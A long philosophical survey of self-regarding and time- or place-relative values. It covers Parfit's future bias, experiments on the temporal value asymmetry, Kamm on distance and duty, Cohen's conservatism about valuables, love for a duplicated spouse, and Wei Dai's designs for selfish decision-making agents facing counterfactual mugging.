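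A present-aim theorist can answer that nothing compensates Ana on Monday either, since all she gets that day is the drill. Brink replies that "Ana on Monday" is not somebody who could be owed compensation, because planning and acting take time, so only people who last through time can have reasons. Parfit himself allows that it may make no sense to speak of the interests of "me-now", but his view requires only that what Ana has reason to do on Monday depends on what she wants on Monday.

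The strength of Brink's reply also depends on what makes Ana on Monday and Ana next year the same person. Parfit thinks this consists only of physical and psychological connections, with no deep further fact. According to a summary of Parfit's *Comments* (1986), this view makes compensation between moments of one life as problematic as compensation between people.

Dufner draws two consequences from thinking of a life as a set of connections. First, connections weaken as people change, so a person might reasonably discount benefits to her distant future self. With a 20% discount, one unit of happiness several decades away would be worth 0.8 now. This would not excuse recklessness, since 100 units of later grief would still count as 80. Second, connections run between people. Dufner cites Brink's own view that friends can come to share beliefs, desires and intentions, much as one person does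 with herself over time. If so, the line between lives is less sharp than the argument from compensation suggests. Dufner's example is someone who plots ruthlessly against a beloved brother to get some extra household items when their parents die, decades from now. Even an egoist might find this a strange thing to want, because the brother is so close to her and the future self who would own the items is so distant.

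Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, sees no special need for an argument to justify the distinction between people and times, since Parfit offers none for giving pain an importance he wouldn't give to the smell of eucalyptus. Adams is right that justification has to stop somewhere. But if the self-interest theorist stops here, she can only tell Proximus that his attitude strikes her as wrong, and hers may strike him the same way. Brink gives her a further reply, that compensation explains why someone who cares about her own life should care about its later parts. This doesn't show that she must put her own life first, and Parfit's composer, who would sacrifice his old age for an opera, can accept Brink's whole argument.

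### Pain yesterday and pain later today

Proximus has an exaggerated form of near bias, which is caring less about what happens to oneself the further in the future it is. Future bias is preferring one's pains to be in the past and one's pleasures in the future. Philosophers have usually condemned near bias, but most people, including philosophers, find future bias sensible. If timing never matters in itself, both biases are mistakes.

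In a 1959 article, Prior asked what someone who says "Thank goodness that's over" is thankful for. It can't be the date, as Lewis's chore showed, and it would be odd to celebrate that the ordeal ended at about the time she spoke. She is glad that it is past. Prior concluded that being past is a real feature of events and not just a relation to whoever is speaking. On Lewis's account, the speaker's relief shows only that her desire is indexed to the time at which she has it.

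Parfit illustrated the preference with a hospital case. He imagines needing a safe operation that must be done without anaesthetic and that patients are afterwards made to forget. He wakes up and can't remember whether he has had it. The nurse has mixed up two patients, so he knows only that either he suffered for ten hours yesterday or he will suffer for one hour later today. He hopes it was the ten hours. This preference passes the marker test from the first section, because a change of date alone reverses it. On the day before the long operation, he would have preferred a life with one hour of pain to a life with ten.

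The amnesia is there to make the comparison fair, because nobody remembers future pain. Parfit adds a version without amnesia, in which he remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. He would rather have had five hours of pain and be finished than have had two hours and face another hour.

An obvious defence of future bias is that people can't do anything about the past. Parfit replies that people dread a torture they can't prevent, and are relieved when it is over, so control can't be what they care about. The defender may say that a general habit of looking ahead is useful even if it does no good in such cases. But paying most attention to the near future is also useful, since there is less time to do anything about it, so if usefulness excuses future bias, it also excuses Proximus's bias towards the near future.

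Future bias may not be good for people. Parfit imagines a man called Timeless, who is as upset by a past agony as by a future one and as pleased by a past holiday as by one he has booked. Timeless gets no relief when an operation is over, which seems mad. But he would be better off in old age, because looking back on his whole life on his last day would please him as much as looking forward to it had on his first. Parfit concludes that the bias is bad for us but doesn't infer that it is irrational. Grief is also bad for us, but a bereaved person isn't making a mistake by grieving.

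Someone who agrees with Prior can say that Timeless overlooks the fact that time passes and his pain is gone. Parfit answers with a story about an exile who hears that his mother, dying in a distant country, faces months of agony. He can do nothing for her. The next day he learns that she did suffer for months, but is already dead. Parfit thinks that in the exile's place he would be hardly less distressed by this news. Yet Parfit looks back on the worst three days of pain in his own life, in 1979, with complete indifference. If the passage of time made past suffering unimportant, it would make the mother's suffering unimportant too.

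In the notation for centred worlds, Parfit's concern for his mother has almost no mark for the time. His concern for himself has marks for both the person and the time, and the mark for the time seems to come with the mark for the person. Brink and others think this counts against future bias, because an attitude that disappears when we think about somebody else looks like a distortion produced by dread.

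### Choices that make future-biased people worse off

Tom Dougherty (2011) argued that future bias is harmful in people who also dislike risk, even though nobody can move a pain into the past. In a version of his argument with simple numbers, a coin toss decides whether a patient has an early course of surgery, with most of the pain on Tuesday, or a late course, with all of it on Thursday. She is made to forget Tuesday and never learns how the coin landed. On Monday a nurse offers her a pill that cuts Thursday's pain by 29 minutes on the early course and adds 30 minutes on the late course. On Wednesday the nurse offers a second pill, which adds 30 minutes on the early course and cuts 29 minutes on the late course.

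| | Early course | Late course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pills | 4 h on Tuesday, 1 h on Thursday | 3 h on Thursday |
| Monday's pill only | 4 h on Tuesday, 31 min on Thursday | 3 h 30 min on Thursday |
| Both pills | 4 h on Tuesday, 1 h 1 min on Thursday | 3 h 1 min on Thursday |

On Monday the patient fears the early course more, since it involves five hours of pain and the late course three. The first pill narrows the gap with only a trivial downside, so she takes it. By Wednesday, Tuesday's four hours no longer matter to her and she fears the late course more, so she takes the second pill. She then has an extra minute of pain whichever way the coin landed. A patient who gave past pain its full weight would have refused the second pill, because the early course would still look worse to her.

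Even if she knows on Monday that she will take Wednesday's pill, she will still accept the first one, because her totals will then differ by 120 minutes rather than 179. She would need some way of stopping herself on Wednesday. Caruso, Latham and Miller, in *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?*, report that about 25% of people are both risk averse and future-biased, and that such people made a series of self-defeating choices of this kind in a 2023 experiment.

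Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan (2015) gave a related argument about regret. Suppose Ana is future-biased and can have a superb dinner on Monday or a fairly good one on Friday. If she chooses Monday, then by Wednesday the superb dinner will matter little to her because it is past, and she will wish she had chosen Friday. Choosing Friday would leave her nothing to regret on Wednesday. If she avoids choices she expects to regret, she will therefore pick the worse dinner, and she might keep postponing her pleasures in this way all her life.

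Both arguments need another attitude besides future bias, and a defender can say that attitude is at fault. This reply is quite convincing for regret. Ana can see on Sunday that Wednesday's regret will come only from where Wednesday falls, and she has no obvious reason to defer to it. The reply is less convincing for risk, since a patient who dislikes risk but isn't future-biased doesn't lose the minute. The defender can still say that preferences which shift with time often leave people worse off when they have to act on them at several times, and that this doesn't show Wednesday's preference is mistaken. Samuel Scheffler defended future bias in a 2021 essay on Parfit's work. Greene et al. report that Brian Hedden considers it permissible but not required, and describe a compromise by Antti Kauppinen, who permits the bias only in people who never act on it. This compromise would excuse Parfit's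 relief in the hospital but not the patient's choice on Wednesday.

### Putting "me" and "now" into the world

Prior's view makes "now" part of the world, and Caspar Hare has proposed doing the same for "me". Most people think that Ana's experiences are present to Ana and Ben's are present to Ben, and that there is no further fact about whose experiences are present. Hare's egocentric presentism adds that one person's experiences are simply present, not just present to that person. On this view, the pain of Hare's toothache is simply present, while the pain of Ben's is present only to Ben.

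This would be an unusually strong defence of favouring oneself. Of two worlds with the same amount of toothache, the one where the pain is present would be worse, so by preferring the other, Hare would be preferring the better world. His values could take the form U(w), because the mark that was previously outside the world would now be a fact within it. The conflict that Sidgwick could not settle would also be easier to resolve, since a person could favour herself and still want the best outcome.

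The difficulty is that everybody can make the same claim. Ana will say that her experiences are the ones that are simply present, and if only one person's are, she and Hare can't both be right. Hare responds by treating points of view the way people who believe that time passes treat dates. Just as it was true in 1900 that 1900 was present, it is true from Ben's point of view that Ben's pain is present. This makes the view consistent, but anyone who accepts it has to think that other people's suffering lacks something that her own has, and can agree with Hare only after replacing his name with her own. Parfit's more modest claim, that a person's relation to her own feelings is more direct than her relation to anyone else's, gives some support to favouring oneself without these consequences. But it only makes favouring oneself permissible, and does not make the favoured outcome better.

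### What people prefer for themselves and for others

Most of these arguments use claims about what people prefer, and until 2008 philosophers had only their own reactions as evidence. That year, *A Wrinkle in Time*, by Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson, reported experiments on what they called the temporal value asymmetry. They asked people to name fair pay for five hours of data entry. *Is the future more valuable than the past?* (Fernandes, 2018) gives the average as $125.04 for work a month in the future and $62.20 for work a month in the past. People also chose wine that was 37% more expensive to thank a friend for a holiday home they were going to use than for one they had already used.

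When the same person considered both the past and the future event, the difference in value disappeared. Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson took this as a sign that participants themselves found the difference irrational. The tendency to value the future event more may not be universal, since Chinese participants valued the past event more in *Culture, temporal focus, and values of the past and the future* (2012).

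People asked for 60% more pay for their own work if it was in the future rather than the past, but set the same pay for a stranger's work at either time. This fits what Parfit expected. Fernandes uses it against explanations like Prior's, because if the openness of the future made future work worth more, it should do so for strangers too. She thinks people feel more strongly about the future because such emotions direct effort to where it can have an effect. Pay is an imperfect measure of any of this, though, because a person can still turn down next month's data entry, and may be naming the price at which she would agree to do it.

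Greene, Latham and colleagues (2020), in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future*, asked people directly about their preferences. They recruited 931 people in the United States online and analysed the answers of 813. Each participant imagined an astronaut five years into a ten-year voyage, who was either the participant or a man called Freddie. In some versions, the food dispenser would serve the astronaut's favourite or most disliked meal on one day of the voyage, and the astronaut woke unsure whether this had already happened. In the others, people on Earth would award the astronaut a community prize or release embarrassing photographs of the astronaut, who could never communicate with Earth again. Participants rated how strongly they would prefer to learn that the event happened yesterday rather than tomorrow, or the reverse. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 7, where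 4 is neutral and higher numbers mean more future bias.

| | Happens to the participant | Happens to Freddie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meal | 5.76 | 4.87 |
| Prize or photographs | 4.15 | 4.47 |

The meals were meant to test pleasure and pain, and the prize and photographs to test goods and evils that the astronaut wouldn't experience. Hare had predicted no bias about goods and evils that a person doesn't experience. He wrote that he would want his wife not to be unfaithful, but would not care whether the infidelity was in the past or the future. His prediction fit the photographs poorly, since about half the participants were future-biased about them. Most weren't future-biased about the prize, but more of them wanted it in the past than were neutral.

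The result for Freddie's meals was more surprising. Participants were less future-biased about his meals than about their own, but a clear majority were still biased, and a second study with 353 new participants found the same. Greene and colleagues suggest that people put themselves in Freddie's place, which is hard to do with a stranger chosen at random from the local area, as in the pay experiment. Parfit similarly thought that he would be less distressed about his mother's past pain if she were alive, because she would by then be indifferent to it herself. People putting themselves in the victim's place might also explain another of the 2008 results, in which they awarded an accident victim 42% more for suffering still to come.

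If the bias extends to other people, it can't be dismissed as a quirk of self-concern. But the astronaut case doesn't quite test Parfit's asymmetry, because Freddie's meal was the same on either day and participants could have used "get it over with" merely to break a tie. Greene and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that people might still choose less total pain for someone else when the amounts differ. For one's own pain, the preference is stronger than a tie-breaker. In *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?*, Greene, Latham and colleagues describe it as an established finding that people prefer more pain in the past to less in the future. The past may still count for something, however. Lee et al. (2020) cite studies in which the value of past sums of money fell steadily with the time elapsed, and think it plausible that pleasures and pains follow the same pattern.

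The pay experiments do not show that people see future bias as irrational. The pay difference disappeared when participants compared the two times, but the bias about meals remained in the astronaut study, where each question mentioned both yesterday and tomorrow. Caruso, Latham and Miller tested whether the two effects would appear under the same conditions, controlling for how easily people could imagine the event. They found no evidence of this, and their results cast some doubt on the pay difference itself.

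Timing also seems to affect how much people mind someone else's pain. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) reports four experiments with 4,698 participants, in which people felt less empathy for someone who would suffer in the future than for someone who was suffering now.

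## Place, and attachment to particular people and things

A centred world marks a person and a time. It doesn't need to mark a place as well, because "here" is wherever that person is at that time. A value that depends on "here" therefore depends on "I" and "now". People might still care about nearness for its own sake, as they care whether a pain is past or future.

People don't seem to care where their own pain happens. If Ana needs an operation, and the surgeon, the pain and the visitors would all be the same, it would be odd for her to mind whether she has it in Porto or Lisbon.

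It is harder to say whether concern for other people should depend on distance. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined a man who cares a great deal about anyone suffering within a mile of him and very little about anyone further away. Parfit thought this irrational because the line at one mile is arbitrary. That criticism would not apply to a man whose concern faded gradually with distance, and philosophers disagree about whether he would be making a mistake.

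### Distance and the duty to rescue

Anyone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, since muddy clothes matter very little next to a child's death. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, based this on the general principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. The principle applies equally to a neighbour's child ten yards away and a stranger in Bengal, because it doesn't refer to distance. Singer granted that people are more likely to help someone in front of them, but denied that nearness gives them a stronger duty to do so. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, added that as far as he knew, nobody had disputed that distance in itself makes no difference to the duty. Help may be less certain to reach the right person far away, and that uncertainty, unlike the distance itself,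 can affect what someone ought to do.

Frances Kamm had in fact disputed it in an article in 2000, and she returned to the subject in *The new problem of distance in morality*, a chapter in the same 2004 book as Singer's. A drowning child and a famine differ in many ways besides distance. For example, a famine has many victims and many possible donors, and a donor rarely knows what her money achieved. So Kamm constructed two cases that differ only in distance. In both, she is visiting a foreign country where many children are drowning, and only she knows. She can save one child by putting the $500 in her pocket into a machine that sets off rescue equipment, which is certain to work. The children are close by in one case and in a distant part of the country in the other. Kamm judges it worse to walk away from the children close by.

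Kamm's reason, according to the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, is that close things loom larger from a human being's perspective, and morality allows people to act from that perspective. Those who do so acquire strong duties to the people near them. But Proximus, Parfit's man with the extreme near bias, could say that today looms larger than next year. Kamm can reply that she is discussing what people owe to others, and that being allowed to act from one's own perspective doesn't make every such act sensible. She then needs a further reason why distance in space should count when distance in time does not.

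Even if Kamm is right, nearness at most strengthens a reason that someone's being in danger already provides. Nobody has a reason to rescue a nearby child who is swimming happily. A stronger duty to help people nearby also doesn't show that anyone values their lives more. Suppose Ana can't help either of two drowning children, one near her and one far away, but a lifeguard she has never met can save one of them. If she doesn't mind which, distance affects what she thinks she must do but not what she wants to happen. She may have an indexical aim, such as not walking past someone in trouble near her, without an indexical preference about who survives.

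### Whether people think distance matters

Joshua Greene, in *Moral Tribes* (2013), describes an experiment that seems to support Kamm. Some participants imagined being on holiday in a country that a typhoon had just hit, where they could help by giving money, and 68% said they had a duty to give. Others imagined being at home while a friend in that country showed them the same scenes by live video, and 34% said so.

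The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann suspected that such differences have little to do with distance. In *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013), they pointed out that people usually learn about nearby victims more directly, are more likely to belong to the same group as them, and can help them more effectively. In five experiments, they varied the distance between a stranger in need and a possible helper separately from these other factors, and asked participants how strongly the helper was obliged to act. Distance alone made no difference to these judgments. Because a study can be too small to detect an effect, they also used Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data support there being no effect.

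Kamm thinks the distance between a helper's belongings and the victim can also matter, as when someone's boat is moored beside a stranger who is drowning a thousand miles from the owner. Nagel and Waldmann tested this idea in *Spatial Distance, Availability of Means, and Moral Obligation Judgments* (2013). They varied where the helper's means were and how effective the help would be, and compared people who judged one case alone with people who judged cases side by side. Having the means close to the victim strengthened the sense of obligation under some conditions. But this distance is between the boat and the stranger, and the owner may be anywhere, so "here" plays no role.

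None of this refutes Kamm, because her argument is about what people owe, not what they believe they owe. But it starts from a judgment about two sets of drowning children that she expects her readers to share. If people give equal ratings once the cases really do match, her argument has less support.

### Valuing this thing and valuing my thing

Ana may care much more about Porto than about a city she has never visited. If distance itself has little to do with it, she presumably cares about particular people and things there, and perhaps about their relation to her. Cohen (2011) distinguished these two kinds of concern in *Rescuing conservatism*, which defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Particular valuing is valuing a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, and not just for the amount of value in it. Personal valuing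 is valuing a thing because of its special relation to oneself. Cohen valued in this second way an eraser that he had kept throughout his academic career, though to anyone else it was a worn piece of rubber.

Cohen accepted that the bias means giving up some value. In a passage quoted on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008), he wrote that "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value". The blog's author thinks everyone is biased towards the people they love, and sees this as a fortunate distortion that may not be strictly rational. Cohen made the bias a principle and extended it to things nobody has a personal connection with. The principle isn't absolute, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes, so a large enough gain could still justify replacing something.

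By the marker test, personal valuing in Cohen's sense is indexical and particular valuing isn't. Suppose that a fire will destroy either the notebook in which Ana found her key lemma or the one in which Ben proved his first theorem. A historian who values Ana's notebook as the particular thing it is wants it to survive, and that preference favours the same world whoever has the mark. Ana may instead want the notebook she herself worked in to survive. That preference favours the world where Ana's notebook survives if the mark is on her, and the world where Ben's survives if the mark is on him.

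But a relation can cause someone to value a thing without being part of what they value. Suppose Ana learns that the notebook on her shelf is Ben's and that hers is in his office. If she asks him to swap, she valued the one on her shelf as the notebook she had worked in. If she can't bear to part with it, she has become attached to that object, and her mistaken memory only explains how the attachment formed. The second value is holder-dependent, since only someone with her past would have it, but it can be stated without the word "I".

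Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's history as a source of its value. A cracked piece of pottery seems worthless until we learn that it came from Machu Picchu. A replica would lack that history, so someone who refuses to trade the original for a replica may just be choosing the more valuable object. Anyone can care about this kind of history, whether or not it involves them.

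Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three explanations of the bias. The first is based on the thing's already existing, and the second on the attitude of valuing it. The third, which Nebel favours, is that destroying a valuable thing is bad for that thing, whereas failing to create its replacement isn't bad for anything. This third explanation doesn't refer to the person doing the valuing.

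A bias towards what exists might still implicitly refer to the present. This can be tested with a case from the blog Philosophy, et cetera, in which time travellers could change the past so that something better was made in place of a thing people now cherish. The blog's author suspects that Cohen wouldn't object. If so, Cohen's bias can be written as a ranking of whole worlds that counts every loss of a valuable thing against a world and is the same at every date.

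The author recalls Cohen saying that personal value is different, as with one's own children. A mother would be horrified if time travellers offered to replace her son with a cleverer boy, although before she conceived him she might have been happy to have either. Her ranking of the world with her son and the world with the cleverer boy has changed. Perhaps she always valued "my child", and those words now refer to her son. Or perhaps she has come to love someone who didn't exist before, in which case her values have changed and needn't refer to herself.

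### Love and a perfect duplicate

Suppose Ben is married to Clara, and engineers make a perfect duplicate of her with all her memories. Whether the duplicate is Clara is a separate question, so assume she is a different person. If Clara then dies, what Ben has lost depends on whether he loved her qualities, Clara herself or their relationship.

If he loved Clara's qualities, such as her wit and kindness, he has lost nothing, because the duplicate has them all, but few people would tell a widower this. The view that we love people's qualities also implies that he should have been ready to leave Clara for someone wittier and kinder, and should have loved her less as these qualities faded. Still, the view explains why people can say what they love about someone, and why it would be strange to love a person and see nothing good in them.

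In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that someone may come to love another person because of her characteristics, but then loves the person and not the characteristics. The love doesn't transfer to someone else who has the same characteristics, or even to someone who has them to a higher degree. In a later essay, *Love's Bond*, he added that lovers want to form a "we" with each other, and that it makes no sense for someone who is part of a "we" to look for a better partner. Christopher Grau's *Love and History* (2010) defends the view that the beloved is irreplaceable, and takes up Robert Kraut's comparison between love and proper names. On a well-known theory of names, "Clara" refers to the woman who was given that name, and not to whoever fits what people believe about her. If love works the same way, Ben's love for Clara began with her and remains directed at her,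 however closely someone else resembles her.

Niko Kolodny objects that this doesn't explain why Ben should love Clara and not some other person, since everyone is a particular person. In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), he argues that the reason to love someone is your relationship with them. A parent, for instance, has a reason to love her own daughter that she doesn't have to love the equally charming girl next door. On this view, Ben's marriage to Clara gives him no reason to love the duplicate, who has never met him, even though she remembers the wedding and loves him for it. Critics say that this directs love at the wrong thing, because Ben cares about Clara and not about the two of them as a couple. The view also has trouble explaining how people can love someone they hardly know.

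Nozick's and Kolodny's views have the same implications for Clara's death, but different implications if the engineers swapped the two women ten years ago and Ben has only just found out.

| What Ben loves | Clara dies and the duplicate survives | The duplicate replaced Clara ten years ago |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clara's qualities | He has lost nothing | He has lost nothing |
| Clara herself | He has lost her | He lost her then, and has taken someone else for her since |
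| His relationship with Clara | He has lost it | He lost it then, but has had ten years with the duplicate, which may give him a reason to love her too |

Of the three, "Clara herself" is the clearest case of a value with no "I" in it, since Clara's sister can want Clara to thrive just as Ben does. "My relationship with my wife" does include an "I", because "my" refers to Ben. Loving Clara for her qualities may include one too, if Ben wants a witty wife for himself, as Lewis's example of wanting a cat suggests.

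But Ben's love must be about more than the relationship. Nolan wanted his loved ones to do well even in a world where he had never existed and so had no relationship with them. If Ben feels the same, his marriage explains why he loves Clara, but part of what he wants is simply for her to do well. He also wants to grow old with her, and that wish is indexical. Most love probably includes both kinds of wish, and Ben's would conflict if Clara would be happier with someone else.

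### Copied toys and copied paintings

*Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (Hood and Bloom, 2008) describes an experiment in which children aged three to six saw a machine that seemed to copy objects. In fact, as the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* explains, an accomplice behind a screen put in a matching object. Some of the children had brought the toy or blanket they slept with every night. Women's Health Today's *The Comfort of Childhood Toys and Attachment* (2017) reports that four of these children refused to have it copied and that 13 of the other 18 wanted the original back, so 17 of the 22 turned down a copy. Among children who had brought an ordinary toy, almost two-thirds kept the copy, according to the retailer Maqio, so a general distrust of the machine doesn't explain the result.

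In a second study, six-year-olds saw a metal goblet and its apparent copy. They thought the copy was worth just as much if they had heard that the goblet was special because it was silver, but often valued the original more if they had heard that it once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The children's responses in the two studies resemble Cohen's two kinds of valuing. A child's own bear matters because of its history with that child, whereas anyone can value a goblet because it was the Queen's.

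These results could show attachment to a particular, but the children may also have thought that the copy was missing something. According to the University of Bristol, the researchers think children believe in an "essence", an invisible property that a machine can't reproduce. If so, the children didn't regard the duplicate as perfect, and they may have been choosing the bear they thought was better. An experiment with a live hamster makes this more plausible. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom found that five- and six-year-olds expected a copied hamster to have more of the original's physical properties than of its memories. Children who treat a bear as a companion may likewise think that a copy won't remember them.

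Refusing a copy needn't reflect any belief, though. Women's Health Today also describes a 2010 experiment in which adults showed more signs of stress when cutting up a photograph of a toy they were attached to than a photograph of an unfamiliar teddy. They presumably knew cutting the photograph wouldn't damage the toy.

In a study by Susan Gelman and Natalie Davidson, summarised in *Developing Hierarchical Schemas and Building Schema Chains Through Practice Play Behavior*, young children usually picked their own object for themselves over an identical new one, but for the experimenter they picked the new or a different object. The children seem to have valued their objects personally, since they might have picked them for the experimenter too if they had thought the objects contained something valuable to everybody. However, they may only have been reluctant to give their things away.

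Adults have more elaborate reasons for preferring originals. *Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments in which people read about an original object and its duplicate. In one, the objects were two very similar paintings, and people thought less of the second if its painter had copied the first than if the likeness was a coincidence. According to The Psychologist, Newman and Bloom concluded that people value an original partly for the creative performance behind it and partly because it came from the artist's own hand. *The Vanity of Small Differences* reports that the amount of contact with the artist affected a work's value much more when there was only one original than when there were 100.

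In later experiments by George Newman and colleagues, students read about an object that had burned in a fire and an exact duplicate made from the same mould. According to the National Arts Program, students told it was a tool overwhelmingly said the duplicate was the same object, while those told it was a sculpture said it wasn't. People were more willing to treat a replica of an artwork like the original if the same artist had made both.

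That last finding is evidence against pure attachment to a particular object. Someone attached to one canvas would object to any substitute, even one by the same painter. These participants seem to have valued a connection with the artist, which a second canvas can also have. That connection is a real though invisible difference between an original and a forgery, so valuing it doesn't require a belief in invisible essences. A better test would use two objects with the same history, such as two prints an artist made from one plate on the same afternoon. If their owner cares which one burns, a difference in the artist's involvement can't be the reason.

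### Home

Suppose Ana grew up in Porto and now lives in Lisbon. If she still wants the river in Porto to be clean, she cares about that particular river, and Ben could want the same without ever having seen it. If she lost interest when she moved and now worries about the river in Lisbon because she swims in it, she cares about the river here, but its being here matters to her only because she is the one swimming. Similarly, a man who fought plans for an incinerator on his street and forgot about them once he moved was probably protecting his own health.

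When Ana is homesick, she wants to be back in Porto herself. Her wish is indexical, but the indexical part is "I", since the place has a name. She is also attached to that particular place, because she probably wouldn't feel that she had come home if developers built an exact copy of her old street in Lisbon. She would have longed for Braga if she had grown up there, but that makes her longing holder-dependent, not indexical. It becomes personal valuing only if she wants to be in her home town as such, in which case Ben, with the same wish, would want to be in a different town.

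Most concern for places is therefore either not indexical or indexical only because of who has it. The exception would be a concern that weakens with distance alone. Kamm has argued for a duty of that kind, but the participants in Nagel and Waldmann's five experiments did not seem to recognise one.

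## How a self-regarding value could arise, and whether it survives reflection

For Ana to have wishes about herself, such as to survive or to finish the proof, something in her brain must single her out from everybody else. Wei Dai, who devised a decision theory described below, found this puzzling in a 2011 post, *Where do selfish values come from?* People seem to care more about themselves than about others, yet nobody is born knowing her own face, her name or any other description of herself, so how does her brain come to favour her?

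Dai also asked whether a selfish agent who could redesign her own values would keep them. The answer was no for two of the three kinds he described.

### How a brain can favour one person

Vladimir Nesov replied in the comments that a brain can use a pointer instead of a description. For example, a computer may store an instruction to read whatever is at a certain position on its own disk, without describing the data there. The instruction would lead to different data if it were copied to another computer, but to the same data if the whole computer were moved to another room. Similarly, a thought about "my welfare" could be about Ana just because it occurs in Ana's brain. This also explains why an emulation of Ana would be concerned about itself. It would inherit her pointer, which would now lead to the emulation.

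A person's nerves could determine whom their self-regarding values are about. Jessica Taylor argued in 2021 that it would be silly for Alice's brain to care as directly about Bob's digestion as about Alice's, because its nerves run only to Alice's stomach. One of Dai's commenters found self-concern unsurprising, since people feel only their own pains, and thought concern for other people's pains was what needed explaining. But nerves don't explain everything about self-concern. Ana cares about the toothache she will have next year, though no nerve connects it to her brain today. She may also care what people say about her after her death, which will never reach her nerves.

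Evolution could explain some of this. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, remarks that a sense of personal identity lets people plan long-term. Without it, someone might jump out of a window, confident that somebody else would hit the ground. Another of Dai's commenters imagined a population of agents with random preferences about whom to help. Each agent dies when it produces a single descendant, so none has living relatives to look after. The commenter reasoned that after a few generations the survivors would be those who put all their effort into their own survival, and a few small groups whose members helped one another. These groups would tend to break down as members died or helped the wrong individual. Selfish preferences could therefore spread even if hardly anyone had them at the start.

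Real animals do have relatives. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, selection favours a gene for helping when

r × b > c

Here c is what the helper loses and b is what the recipient gains, both measured in offspring. Their relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same gene as the helper from a common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, so the rule favours helping a sister who gains more than twice what the helper loses, or a cousin who gains more than eight times as much. If feelings matched the rule exactly, a person would have a self-weight of 1 towards an identical twin, 2 towards a sister and 8 towards a cousin.

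There is little reason to expect an exact match. People grow fond of those they grow up with, whether or not they are related, and a woman's love for her adopted son does not come from mistaking him for a genetic relative. Selection also cannot have prepared people for being copied. Armstrong points out that duplication and artificial amnesia played no part in human evolution, so intuitions about them may be unreliable.

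Another suggestion in the comments was that infants first form a concept of a person that applies to themselves and to others, and then learn to care about themselves and others at different rates. The more strongly they catch other people's emotions, the faster they learn to care about others. They feel those emotions less strongly than their own, so they end up somewhat selfish. This is conjecture, but it would explain why self-concern is a matter of degree.

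Another commenter wondered whether people's values are really selfish, or whether people unknowingly assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. In the second case, selfishness would rest on a false belief, and careful thought should remove it. But an egoist can agree that Ben's pain is as real as her own, which is also how she answered Thomas Nagel's similar charge.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

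Dai accepted that if people are selfish, evolution made them so. He wanted to know how a selfish agent makes decisions, because that affects what it will think of its own values when it examines them. He described three possible designs for such an agent.

A perception-based agent judges outcomes by what it will itself perceive. For example, AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner, predicts its future inputs and acts to maximize the reward they contain. Such an agent's values are indexical because the perceptions that count are its own.

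A description-based agent has a fixed utility function over worlds that includes a detailed description of one individual, such as "the woman with this genome and this childhood". If the agent fits the description, it will behave selfishly, but its values have the form U(w) and fail every test for indexicality. Dai thought humans couldn't have started out this way because they are born without such a description, but they might later turn themselves into agents of this kind.

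A narrowing agent starts by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. If Ana were such an agent and saw a heron land on her balcony, she would stop caring about everybody who hadn't seen it. After enough observations, she would care only about herself. At any moment her values would have the form U(w), but they would keep changing, and how they changed would depend on who she was.

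Narrowing would not rule out a perfect duplicate with the same experiences. A Dr. Evil whose values worked this way would therefore mind his duplicate's torture as much as his own, at least until one of them saw something the other didn't. Elga's Dr. Evil doesn't care about duplicates, so his values must work differently.

### Paying after the coin has landed

Dai tested these designs on a problem from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being who never lies and can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks Ana for $100. On heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Ana knows nothing of this until Omega tells her that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money. They will never meet again.

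Paying now gains her nothing. But before the toss, being someone who would pay had an expected value of

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

while being someone who would refuse had an expected value of zero. If Ana had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay. She would have been glad to sign it, so what should she do without it?

A perception-based Ana refuses to pay. Once she hears "tails", she gives heads a probability of zero, and paying makes every future she still thinks possible $100 worse. Some commenters doubted that AIXI could face this problem. AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer could run AIXI, so none of those worlds can contain it. But the result is clear for a simpler agent that considers just two worlds, one for heads and one for tails.

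A narrowing Ana also refuses. She has seen the coin land tails, so she no longer cares about the Ana in the heads world, who has not seen this and would collect the $10,000. Dai supposed that a narrowing agent uses a variant of his updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow whichever policy looked best before it had observed anything. She therefore still gives the heads world a weight of one half, whereas the perception-based agent no longer believes in it. A description-based agent that uses updateless decision theory pays, because Ana fits the description in both worlds.

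Before the toss, both agents that refuse to pay would have wanted to turn themselves into agents that pay. They are therefore not reflectively consistent, because a reflectively consistent agent, judging by its own values, would not want to replace those values or its decision rule.

It's debatable whether refusing is a mistake. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, people who follow either of the main decision theories in academic philosophy, causal and evidential, would refuse. Whether it is better to be a payer also depends on whom one expects to meet. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is p, a payer can expect 4,950 × (1 − p) dollars and a refuser 10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%.

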